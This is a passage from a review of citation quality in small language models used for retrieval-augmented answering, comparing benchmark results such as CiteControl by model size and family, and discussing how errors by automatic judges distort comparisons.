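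Buchmann and Gurevych cite this work when they warn that the accuracy of automatic judges can drop to about 50% in complex cases. With four labels, that is still better than the roughly 28% a judge would score by always choosing the most common one. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. More worryingly, judges often labelled partially supportive evidence as supportive, apparently because the passage and the answer shared keywords. A judge that makes this mistake would accept the incomplete evidence in "28 March 2004 [4]", and would therefore overrate any model that tends to cite too few passages.

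Hu and colleagues also labelled 215 samples from ALCE by hand and used them to test TRUE, the judge ALCE itself uses, which they call AutoIS. TRUE correctly classified 54% of the samples as supported or unsupported, though the exact figure is uncertain with so few samples.

Recent models do far better at telling good citations from bad ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, assembled 1,453 scientific citations, each with the passage that should support it. About a third are correct, and the rest fall into nine categories of error. Eight models had to choose among the ten labels, and the researchers then also scored the same replies simply as correct or incorrect. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen, with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The measure is macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight:

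| Model | Correct or incorrect | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 93.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 96.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen-3.5 397B | 95.4 | 60.1 |

The model with 14 billion parameters is almost as good as one 28 times its size at rejecting bad citations, though much worse at explaining what is wrong with them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a judge on local hardware. However, the task is easier than checking a real answer. Annotators wrote most of the errors on purpose, and nearly half of the incorrect citations cite a passage with nothing to support the claim, which is the easiest error to spot. Only 25 of the 1,453 citations have partial evidence, so the high scores are weak evidence about the mistake that Hu and colleagues found to be common. Liu and colleagues also found that models tend to silently correct a wrong name in a citation before judging it, and so miss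 the error.

Automatic judges are also less reliable when they can't access a source or its page numbers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misrepresented sources but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers for court decisions are hard to obtain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared an automatic verifier with people who had not seen its results. The two agreed on only 46% of a sample, partly because the verifier couldn't distinguish a nonexistent source from one it had failed to reach.

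### What judge error does to a comparison

Suppose that 60% of model A's statements and 70% of model B's are truly supported, and that GPT-5.4-mini judges both with the error rates from the table above. Out of 100 statements by model A, 60 are supported, and the judge accepts 82% of those, or 49.2. It also accepts 14% of the 40 unsupported ones, or 5.6, so the measured support rate is 54.8%. The same calculation for model B gives 61.6% (57.4 + 4.2).

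In general, if s is the true support rate, a the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate, then

measured rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − a − r)

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − r)

| Judge | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (a = 14%, r = 18%) | 54.8% | 61.6% | 6.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B (a = 2%, r = 47%) | 32.6% | 37.7% | 5.1 points |

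Both judges shrink the gap, which makes it harder to tell apart from chance. To detect it with the same confidence, a researcher needs more than twice as many statements with GPT-5.4-mini as with a perfect judge, and almost four times as many with GPT-OSS-120B.

Scores from different judges are not comparable. If one paper uses GPT-5.4-mini to judge model A and another uses GPT-OSS-120B to judge model B, the better model appears 17 points worse.

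A single judge keeps the models in the right order as long as its error rates are the same for both, but they may differ. Suppose model B often combines facts from several passages, which judges find harder to verify, while model A mostly copies single sentences. If the judge wrongly rejects 30% of B's supported statements instead of 18%, B's measured rate falls to 49.0 + 4.2 = 53.2%, below A's. The order reverses once B's false-reject rate passes about 28%. This could distort comparisons between small and large models in particular, if their answers differ in style.

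A researcher who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − r)

For model A, (0.548 − 0.14) / 0.68 gives back 0.60. The rates have to come from a sample that people have labelled, ideally a separate one for each model and always from the same kind of text. Old rates may not apply to new data. In the study of fake citations, a rule for accepting some of the verifier's results without review passed validation on earlier data but failed on the new collection.

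### Questions with known evidence

Scoring citations against a list of the right passages requires no judge, so it avoids these errors. Buchmann and Gurevych built their benchmark, CiteControl, around such lists because they considered automatic judges too error-prone. Each question comes with about 20 passages, and the average number needed ranges from one to 2.4, depending on the dataset.

This certainty limits what CiteControl can test. Because a program also checks the answers, they must leave little room for variation, and their average length ranges from one word to about six. A model that cites properly in its first sentence but has stopped citing by the fifth would lose no points on such questions. CiteControl also has no questions whose answers combine independent facts from several passages, as a list does, because the researchers found no suitable data.

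The passage sets are artificial too. For three of the four datasets, Buchmann and Gurevych added unrelated or misleading passages to the ones with the evidence until there were about 20. One dataset consists of invented news articles, and in another GPT-OSS-120B replaced the real names with fictional ones so that models could not rely on text they had seen in training. A real search can return three pages that repeat the same fact, an outdated version of it, or nothing useful, and models may cite better or worse under those conditions than in the benchmark. Like an automatic judge, a comparison of passage numbers can't detect a post-rationalised citation.

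## How often do small models omit or misplace citations?

How often small models omit or misplace citations depends mainly on how many passages a statement needs and how long the answer is. When one passage is enough and the answer is a short phrase, most models with 3 billion parameters or more cite the right passage over 95% of the time. When the evidence is spread across several passages, the same models usually cite only some of them. In longer answers, small models also leave many sentences without a citation.

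The clearest figures come from CiteControl, the benchmark with known evidence, on which Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models. Sixteen have between 0.6 and 120 billion parameters. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, whose sizes are not public.

### Four kinds of question

Buchmann and Gurevych tested whether citing gets harder as the link between answer and evidence gets more complicated. Their four datasets differ in how many passages the reader needs and in whether those passages contain the answer word for word.

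| Dataset | Task | Passages needed | Answer appears word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | Find a phrase in one paragraph | 1 | Yes |
| BoolQ-M | Answer yes or no from one paragraph | 1 | No |
| MuSiQue | Follow a chain of two to four facts | 2–4 | Only in the last passage of the chain |
| NeoQA | Link facts from two news articles, or work out the time between two events | 2 | In one article for linked facts, in neither for time spans |

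The Kinshasa question is of the MuSiQue kind, and [4] is the last passage of its chain.

The other passages in the prompt are more misleading in some datasets than in others. In RepliQA, most of them come from the same document as the right one, and in NeoQA they cover the same series of invented events. In BoolQ-M, they come from unrelated questions. On average, the right BoolQ-M paragraph contains 72% of the question's words and the others contain 27%, so a model can find it fairly easily from the question alone.

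### Recall by model size

The table gives filtered recall, which covers only correctly answered questions. Because the scoring allows one extra citation, a model gets full marks on RepliQA and BoolQ-M if the right passage comes first or second.

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.1 | 98.6 | 46.0 | 48.6 |
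| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.5 | 89.9 | 50.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94.5 | 96.1 | 40.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0 | 99.6 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.6 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.6 | 99.7 | 69.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Phi-4-Mini (4B) | 95.4 | 97.6 | 53.5 | 63.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 99.2 | 99.4 | 75.4 | 72.2 |
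| Ministral-8B | 98.3 | 99.8 | 44.0 | 52.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 70.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.6 | 99.6 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

On questions that need one passage, models gain almost nothing from growing beyond about 3 or 4 billion parameters, because their scores are already near the maximum. On RepliQA, Llama's score rises from 41.4 at 1 billion parameters to 97.1 at 3 billion, and Qwen3's rises from 83.5 at 0.6 billion to 99.0 at 4 billion.

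Llama-3.2-1B's result on RepliQA is the best evidence that answering and citing are separate skills. The model gave the right phrase for 63% of the questions, which it could hardly do by guessing, but it cited the right paragraph for fewer than half of those. Its other low scores are harder to interpret. It correctly answered 58% of the yes-or-no questions, when guessing would give 50%, and 19% of the six-option NeoQA questions, when guessing would give about 17%. Many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and a model that guessed has no passage to cite.

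All the models do worse on MuSiQue, including GPT-5.2, which scores 87.0. Extra parameters help much more here. Qwen3 rises from 40.9 at 1.7 billion parameters to 63.2 at 4 billion and 76.1 at 32 billion. Qwen3-0.6B scores 50.0, but on only about 27 questions. The true gain may be larger, because Qwen3-32B answered 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 35% for Qwen3-4B, so the smaller model's score probably covers easier questions.

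Wrong answers explain part of the small models' low citation recall on MuSiQue. Qwen3-4B's recall is 44.0 over all questions and 63.2 over those it answered correctly.

More parameters do not always help. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.3-70B has a filtered recall of 49.1, below the 54.3 of Llama-3.1-8B. The filter did not cause this gap, since the larger model also trails over all the questions, at 41.1 against 44.7. It also answered fewer of them correctly (30% against 36%), which fits the correlation of 0.745 between answer scores and filtered recall across models and datasets. The two Llama models come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

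### Missing passages and wrong passages

Low recall can mean that a model cited nothing, cited too few passages or cited the wrong ones. Buchmann and Gurevych counted these cases separately for correct answers with incomplete evidence.

On the one-passage questions, nearly all the failures are wrong citations. Llama-3.2-1B failed 772 times on RepliQA, citing the wrong paragraph in 674 cases and giving no citation marker in the other 98. All 703 of its failures on BoolQ-M were wrong citations, as were all 49 of Qwen3-0.6B's failures on RepliQA.

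On MuSiQue, models usually fail by stopping too early. The table covers a selection of models. Its first column gives the ratio of failures to correct answers, and the other columns describe only the failures.

| Model | Correct answers with incomplete evidence | Failures with no citation | Average shortfall in citations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 20 of 278 | 1.7 | 35.8% |
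| Llama-3.2-3B | 93% | 0 of 555 | 1.3 | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 0 of 734 | 1.3 | 86.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 81% | 1 of 429 | 0.8 | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97% | 0 of 698 | 1.5 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 0 of 562 | 1.3 | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 0 of 761 | 1.3 | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0 of 504 | 1.0 | 88.8% |

The first column is more useful to a reader than average recall, which can be mistaken for the share of answers that are fully checkable. Llama-3.1-8B has a recall of 54.3, but only 17% of its correct answers came with all the evidence, because a typical answer cited one passage and omitted one or two others.

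In this experiment, the models very rarely omitted citations entirely. Of the 18 models' 10,775 failures on MuSiQue, only 26 had no citation, and 20 of those came from Llama-3.2-1B. That model mostly cited wrong passages, but the others in the table usually chose useful passages when they cited. A reader who opened the cited passages would therefore find relevant text, but not enough to complete the chain of reasoning.

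On NeoQA, errors are split more evenly between omitted and misplaced citations. When Llama-3.2-3B failed, it gave an average of 0.6 citations too few, and only 54% of those it gave were correct. When Phi-4-Mini failed, it gave an average of 0.3 citations too many, and 42% of its citations were correct.

### Why the earlier steps go missing

Recall on MuSiQue is highest for the last passage of the chain, which contains the answer, and drops sharply for earlier passages. In the Kinshasa example, a model usually cites [4] and omits [2].

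Word overlap with the answer may explain this. On average, the last passage contains 97% of the words in the correct answer, while the earlier ones contain between 7% and 12%, about the same as the irrelevant passages (10%). A model that looks for support by matching its answer to the passages therefore has a strong clue for the last step and none for the others.

The lack of a matching phrase cannot be the whole explanation, because the same models are almost perfect on BoolQ-M, where no passage needs to contain the word "yes". NeoQA offers a better test. The answer to one of its time-span questions, such as "28 days", appears in neither article, while the answer to a linked-fact question appears in one of them. Most models had higher recall on the time-span questions. They also found the earlier article of a linked pair less often than they found the articles for a time span. Buchmann and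 Gurevych infer that an obvious match in one article leads models to neglect the other. But the two kinds of question also differ in other ways. For example, a time-span question names both events, which gives the model two things to look for.

A search program does better on the earlier steps. Buchmann and Gurevych gave a neural retriever called Dragon the question and the correct answer, and it reached a recall of 70.4 on MuSiQue, higher than any tested model with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Unlike the models, it found passages three steps before the answer more often than passages two steps before, probably because the question helps to identify the start of the chain. Having the answer in advance gave Dragon an advantage, but its result shows that the passages contain enough clues for a simple program to find most of the evidence.

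### Why later citations are less precise

For most models, the first citation after an answer is the most likely to be right, and precision falls with each later one. The GPT models are an exception and remain precise to the last citation. Buchmann and Gurevych take the decline as a sign that models list citations roughly in order of confidence. That would fit the results for chains, since the passage containing the answer is the easiest to recognise and the others require more guesswork.

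Under-citing is hard to fix by simply asking for more citations, because the model would probably add more useless passages along with some of the missing ones. Among the failures on MuSiQue and NeoQA, models that came closer to the right number of citations also tended to have lower precision. Phi-4-Mini, for example, fell only 0.8 citations short on MuSiQue, compared with 1.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, but a third of its citations were wrong.

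### Does it matter if the model has seen the answer before?

Data contamination means that a model's training text already contained the facts a benchmark tests. Buchmann and Gurevych expected this to make citations worse, because a model that learned the answer in training can rely less on the passages.

To test this, they asked the models the RepliQA and MuSiQue questions without any passages. They counted a question as contaminated if the answer scored above 0.7 for word overlap with the correct one, counted it as uncontaminated if the score was below 0.3, and left out the rest. This does not work for yes-or-no questions, which a model can often guess, so for those they compared the original BoolQ, a public dataset, with their own version that has fictional names.

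Contamination, where a model can already answer a question from memory, improved citation for some models and worsened it for others on RepliQA and BoolQ. On MuSiQue, models clearly cited more of the evidence for such questions. This may be because a model that knows the whole chain of facts can recognise each passage that belongs to it, or because the questions it can answer from memory are easier.

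### Longer answers have more unmarked sentences

CiteControl's answers are a few words long and its prompts contain three worked examples, which probably explains why models almost never forgot to cite. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, set a less controlled task. They gave each model ten passages and a question that called for a free-form answer, and told it to end every factual sentence with one to three citations. The prompt contained no worked examples. These are the results over 3,000 questions for two pairs of models:

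| Model | Statements per answer | Statements with no citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.4 | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.9 | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.5 | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.5 | 16.1% |

Some of these statements did not need a citation. Human annotators reviewed 1,200 answers from four models, including both Llama models, and found that about 13% of the statements did not come from the passages. Most of these followed from an earlier sentence in the answer. If that share holds for the whole test, Llama-3-70B omitted very few necessary citations, while Llama-3-8B omitted them for roughly one statement in eight.

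Omitted citations account for about half of the difference in citation quality between Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B. An automatic judge based on GPT-4o rated the citations from 0 to 1. When statements without a citation counted against a model, the 70B model scored 0.909 and the 8B model scored 0.800, a gap of 0.109. When only statements with a citation counted, the gap was 0.055.

The 95% for Qwen2.5-7B is poor evidence about models of that size. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B put a marker on 96% of the claims it took from its passages, although Qwen2.5-0.5B did so for only 12%. The prompt used by Xu and colleagues may have caused the difference between the two studies' results for the 7B model. They told the model to write brief reasoning between two tags before its answer, and a program then deleted everything between the tags. If the model wrote the tags incorrectly, its reasoning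 would have stayed in the answer and counted as unmarked statements, which would also explain why its answers were so long.

Longer answers generally had a larger share of unmarked statements, with a correlation of 0.679 across combinations of model and dataset. Even the two LongCite models, which have 8 and 9 billion parameters and were trained to cite, left about 44% of their statements unmarked, in answers that averaged almost nine statements. Chaganti's finding that a 4-billion-parameter model left more than half of its sentences uncited also comes from long texts, which were whole research briefs.

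### A small and a large Llama on medical questions

In *Generating Long-Form Answers to Biomedical Questions*, Bakker and Kamps compared small and large models on 30 questions from the biomedical track of TREC 2025. For each question, every model received the same ten abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and had to cite one to three of them in every sentence. To save memory, they ran the 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

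| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sentences with a supporting citation | 73.8% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| Citations that support their sentence | 92.4% | 83.1% | 79.0% |
| Citations that contradict their sentence | 3.5% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Seconds to write an answer | 4.8 | 4.9 | 37.8 |

The smaller Llama left about a quarter of its relevant sentences without support, twice the share of the larger one, but its citations were more often right. Readers would have to check more sentences independently but would waste less time on abstracts that don't help. The test had only 30 questions, so the exact size of both gaps is uncertain.

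A 350-token limit on answers may have exaggerated the small model's omissions. Its answers were long and tended to break off at the limit, before the last sentence's citation marker. In the example that Bakker and Kamps print, the last of eleven sentences is cut off this way. If every answer ended like that and the assessors counted the fragments, this alone would lower the first figure by about 9 points, which is most of the gap between the two Llama models.

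Bakker and Kamps also tested PISCO, a method that makes small models faster by condensing each abstract into eight vectors. It cut the writing time of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 4.8 to 3.1 seconds, but only 9.5% of the relevant sentences had a supporting citation with PISCO. The researchers attribute the low citation rate mainly to PISCO's training, which had taught the model to give very short answers.

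### Research papers and clinical guidelines

Small models score even lower when they have to find and combine several research papers. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (Kelber, Jobst and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 108 such questions and compared their citations with a list of correct references. Llama-3.2-3B cited 16.5% of the correct references (recall), and 19.1% of its citations were correct (precision). Llama-3.1-8B had a recall of 23.5% and a precision of 26.5%. Much of the shortfall may come from the search system, which covered only 165,000 papers and could not return any others. Both models used the same system, so the difference of about 7 points on each measure is more informative about the models themselves.

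Omission also occurs in commercial models that are probably larger than 8 billion parameters. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 clinical questions and told them to follow every claim with an exact quotation from a medical guideline. Three lightweight models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, left between 25% and 50% of their claims uncited. The other eleven left at most 8% uncited. These figures may overstate the omissions a little, because each citation was credited only to the claim just before it, so if a model used one quotation for two sentences, one of them counted as uncited. However, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini left no claim uncited under the same instructions and scoring rule.

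## Do model families differ at the same size?

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a common design and are trained in a similar way, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi or Google's Gemma. On CiteControl's one-passage questions, scores differ widely between families for the smallest models but very little for larger ones. Filtered recall on RepliQA is 41.4 for Llama-3.2-1B and 94.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, but all three 8-billion-parameter models score between 98.3 and 99.6.

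Larger gaps remain on MuSiQue, where answering a question requires a chain of two to four passages. The table lists the small models that Buchmann and Gurevych tested, grouped by size.

| Size | Model | Reasoned first | Answered correctly | Recall, all questions | Filtered recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1B | Llama-3.2-1B | No | 11.5% | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 1.1% | 30.5 | 50.0 |
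| | Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 29.7% | 31.8 | 40.9 |
| 3–4B | Llama-3.2-3B | No | 24.7% | 39.1 | 46.0 |
| | Phi-4-Mini | No | 21.8% | 41.2 | 53.5 |
| | Qwen3-4B | Yes | 34.7% | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | No | 36.4% | 44.7 | 54.3 |
| | Ministral-8B | No | 26.7% | 31.3 | 44.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | Yes | 50.4% | 54.9 | 68.0 |

A Qwen3 model has the highest filtered recall in every size group. At 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 leads Llama by 13.7 points and Ministral by 24.0. Each of these three scores covers more than 600 questions, so the gaps are probably not due to chance. The Qwen3-0.6B score covers only about 27 questions and could easily be 10 points higher or lower by chance.

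### Did reasoning give Qwen3 its lead?

Unlike the Llama, Phi and Ministral models, the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. When reasoning through the Kinshasa question, a model may write that [2] names the capital and [4] reports the coup, and then it only has to copy the two numbers. Buchmann and Gurevych report no Qwen3 results without reasoning, so their table can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of family.

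Their figures do contain a clue. Let R be the recall over all questions, F the filtered recall and p the share of questions that the model answered correctly. Then the recall on the questions it got wrong is

W = (R − pF) / (1 − p)

For Qwen3-8B, this gives (54.9 − 0.504 × 68.0) / 0.496 = 41.6, compared with 39.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 comes last, with 33.8 against 36.8 for Llama and 37.8 for Phi. So Qwen3's lead over these models comes mostly from questions it answered correctly. This fits the reasoning explanation, because a successful chain of reasoning produces both the answer and the passage numbers, whereas a general skill at citing should also help when the answer is wrong. The evidence is weak, though, because Qwen3 got fewer questions wrong and those were probably harder.

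Reasoning is not necessary for good recall on chains. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and did not reason, had a filtered recall of 75.4 on MuSiQue, compared with 69.7 for Qwen3-14B. It also led over all questions, with 64.7 to 57.8. Qwen3 was ahead of Phi at 4 billion parameters but behind it at 14 billion, so it is risky to recommend a whole family based on one model.

Other researchers have compared the same model with reasoning on and off, but they used larger models and different tasks. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that reasoning helped three 32-billion-parameter models on nearly all of its tasks, which involve writing long texts from supplied information. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning raised macro-F1 for classifying citation errors by an average of 13 points, but the gain was only 1.4 points when they scored the same replies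 simply as correct or incorrect.

Results from commercial search systems are mixed. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning systems from the same provider. Perplexity's reasoning system misrepresented the source in 18.0% of its citations, compared with 34.1% for its non-reasoning system, but the reasoning system also gave half as many citations. xAI's two systems differed by at most 2.1 points. Reasoning probably explains part of Qwen3's lead on MuSiQue, but we can't estimate how much from these results.

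### Each model answered different questions

Filtered recall scores each model on different questions, so it can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a test has five easy questions and five hard ones. Model A answers only the easy ones correctly, with a citation recall of 0.70. Model B answers all ten correctly, with a citation recall of 0.80 on the easy ones and 0.50 on the hard ones. Model B cites better on the easy questions, which both models answer correctly, but its filtered recall is 0.65, lower than model A's 0.70.

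This effect probably works against Qwen3-8B, which answered the most questions. Suppose it correctly answered every question that Llama-3.1-8B did (36.4% of the test) and another 14.0% besides. Even if it cited perfectly on all the extra questions, its recall on the shared ones would be

(0.504 × 68.0 − 0.140 × 100) / 0.364 = 55.7

That is still above Llama's 54.3, and the true figure is probably higher because perfect citation on the extra questions is implausible. The two sets of questions won't overlap exactly as assumed, but the filter probably didn't create Qwen3's lead over Llama.

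The filter can also exclude a good answer because of its style. If a reference answer in RepliQA has five words and a model puts them in a ten-word sentence, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the word-overlap score is 0.67, just below the required 0.7. This may explain why Qwen3-0.6B was counted as answering only 14.2% of the RepliQA questions but cited the right paragraph for 75.9% of them.

For someone choosing a model, the share of questions with both a correct answer and the right citation is more useful than filtered recall alone. On RepliQA, where one source paragraph is enough to answer each question, this is the share answered correctly multiplied by filtered recall. It is 26% for Llama-3.2-1B, 12% for Qwen3-0.6B and 67% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-0.6B does worse than Llama-3.2-1B on this measure, even though its filtered recall is much higher.

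### The order changes with the task and the prompt

Llama and Ministral make a cleaner comparison, because neither used reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.3 points higher than Ministral in filtered recall on MuSiQue and 13.4 points higher over all questions. In Bakker and Kamps's medical test, Llama's citations were also correct more often than a Mistral model's. These results are weak evidence about Mistral's current small models, however, because the Ministral model in CiteControl dates from October 2024, although the paper cites a 2026 report on the newer Ministral 3.

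Llama also beats Qwen3 on one task with longer answers. Buchmann and Gurevych tested models on QASPER, which has questions about research papers, and GovReport, which asks for a summary of a US government report in up to 15 sentences. An entailment model checked whether the two highest-ranked passages supported each statement. The researchers also used BM25, a search program that matches words, to select two passages for the same statements.

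| Statements judged as supported | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| QASPER, model's own citations | 46.3% | 62.6% |
| QASPER, passages chosen by BM25 | 52.7% | 57.5% |
| GovReport, model's own citations | 59.0% | 43.6% |
| GovReport, passages chosen by BM25 | 81.6% | 55.0% |

Llama's lead on GovReport seems to come from how it writes rather than how it cites. The same search program found support for far more of Llama's sentences than of Qwen3's, so Qwen3's sentences were harder to support, or harder for the judge to recognise as supported. Sentences that combine three or more passages would have this effect, because the judge received only two. On QASPER, Qwen3 chose better passages than the search program and Llama chose worse ones, which is better evidence that the models differ in how well they cite.

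Yeginbergen and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with Gemma-3-12B, which is 50% larger, under the same settings. The models had to name a document and copy the supporting words from it. The F1 scores below are first for choosing the right document, then for quoting the right passage within it. BioASQ has medical questions, and ExpertQA has questions from 32 fields.

| Dataset | Document, Qwen3 | Document, Gemma | Quotation, Qwen3 | Quotation, Gemma |
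|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 33.9 | 18.2 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| BioASQ | 58.1 | 36.6 | 6.2 | 28.8 |
| ExpertQA | 56.4 | 42.2 | 5.6 | 16.0 |

Qwen3 is better at choosing documents, and Gemma is at least as good at quoting them. But most of Gemma's advantage in quoting disappears when software forces the models to copy exactly. Qwen3's score then rises to 17.4 on BioASQ and 27.2 on ExpertQA, compared with 20.8 and 27.3 for Gemma. Much of Qwen3's apparent weakness in quoting was probably trouble following the format, which a designer can fix without changing models.

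Prompts can produce even larger differences. In *Cited but Unused*, Llama-3.1-8B marked 98% of the claims it took from its passages, and Qwen2.5-7B marked almost as high a share. Llama answered from memory about twice as often as Qwen. In the test by Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B left nearly all of its statements uncited, possibly because of the prompt. A reader who saw only that test would conclude that Qwen models of this size hardly ever cite.

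### Seventeen small models on Russian questions

The widest recent comparison of small models favours Qwen, but it did not score citations, so a model could get full marks without citing anything. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions in Russian, 100 from each of five datasets. Each model received the reference documents directly, so a poor search could not affect the result. Three language models scored the answers from 0 to 1 for correctness and for faithfulness, which here means whether the supplied documents support the answer.

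| Size | Model | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2B | Vikhr-Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 3–4B | Phi-4-mini | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 7–8B | Llama-2-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| | Mistral-7B v0.2 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| | Saiga-Llama3-8B | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.40 | 0.58 |
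| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that does not reason before it answers, was almost exactly as faithful as the original and took about a third of the time (71 seconds per answer against 205). Qwen's lead on this test therefore does not seem to depend on reasoning. Its lead in citing chains of passages may still depend on it, since most of the questions in this test ask for a single fact.

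Later training can change a model enough that it behaves differently from others in its family. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model to reason, and the resulting model's faithfulness is 0.19 lower than that of Qwen2.5-7B.

Several of the models compared with Qwen had a disadvantage. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, two years before Qwen3, and the newer Llama models in the test are versions other developers had retrained for Russian. The researchers didn't tell the models to answer in Russian, and some switched to English, so the scores partly reflect language ability. The researchers also gave every model the same prompt and acknowledge that it may not suit all of them.

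To fit the models into ordinary memory, the researchers used quantised versions, which store each parameter with fewer bits. Most of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used about 4 bits and most of the smaller ones about 5. The larger models therefore lost more precision, which may have narrowed the gap between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

One of the three judges, Qwen3-8B, was also one of the models being evaluated, so it could have favored its own answers. Baturova and colleagues chose judges from three families to reduce this kind of bias, and the judges agreed closely with one another. But the researchers tested the judges on deliberately mismatched questions, answers and documents, which are much easier to reject than an answer with one unsupported detail.

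The same doubt applies to *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), which used a Qwen model to score how fully answers cover a question. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.581 on datasets with short, known answers and 0.733 on open-ended ones, compared with 0.552 and 0.644 for Gemma-3-4B. But on financial questions Gemma scored 0.233 and Qwen 0.132, so a Qwen judge does not always score a Qwen model higher.

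### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

To compare families fairly, researchers would give every model the same passages in the same order and the same output token limit. They would choose models released at about the same time and run them at the same level of quantisation. They would test models both with and without reasoning where possible, and try several prompts, since any one prompt may resemble one family's training examples more than another's.

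To remove the effect of different questions, they could compare two models only on the set S of questions that both answered correctly:

gap = average over S of (recall of A − recall of B)

The size of S matters too. A comparison with Qwen3-0.6B on MuSiQue could include at most about 27 questions. Adding a weak model also leaves mostly easy questions in S, so recall over all questions is worth reporting alongside the gap.

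*Jarvis* (2026) comes close to this design and tests newer small models than the other studies. It describes a voice assistant that answers questions about a research paper during a meeting. The researchers changed only the model and kept the prompts, the rules that constrain the output and the randomness setting the same. They compared the models only on questions that all four had answered, because each model refuses different questions and would otherwise score better by refusing the hard ones.

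Each model received a whole paper, split into numbered sentences, and had to cite the sentences that supported its answer. The citation score is the share of correct answers whose cited sentences overlap with the annotated evidence.

| Model | QASPER | COVID-QA | CHI-180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6% | 90.8% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.7% | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92.7% | 93.4% | 91.0% |
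| Qwen3.6-35B | 91.9% | 92.9% | 91.3% |

The 4-billion-parameter model is never more than about 4 points behind Qwen3.6-35B, and the real gaps may be smaller. The researchers inspected the larger model's 60 citation misses on QASPER and found that most of the cited sentences were close to the evidence or did support the answer. Counting the valid citations as correct raised that model's score from 90.7% to 98.0%.

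However, the score requires only one overlapping sentence, so a model can score well without citing all the evidence. Each model's citation score still depends on which questions it answered correctly. All four models are Qwen models, so the experiment doesn't compare families, though its design would suit such a comparison.

Training is harder to hold fixed, because model families differ partly in how they are trained. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* provides separate citation weights for Granite 3.2 8B, and a comparison could reasonably test the model with or without them. Testing only the plain models would show which family cites best by default, but including additions like these would be more useful to someone building a system.

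### Do better answers come with better citations?

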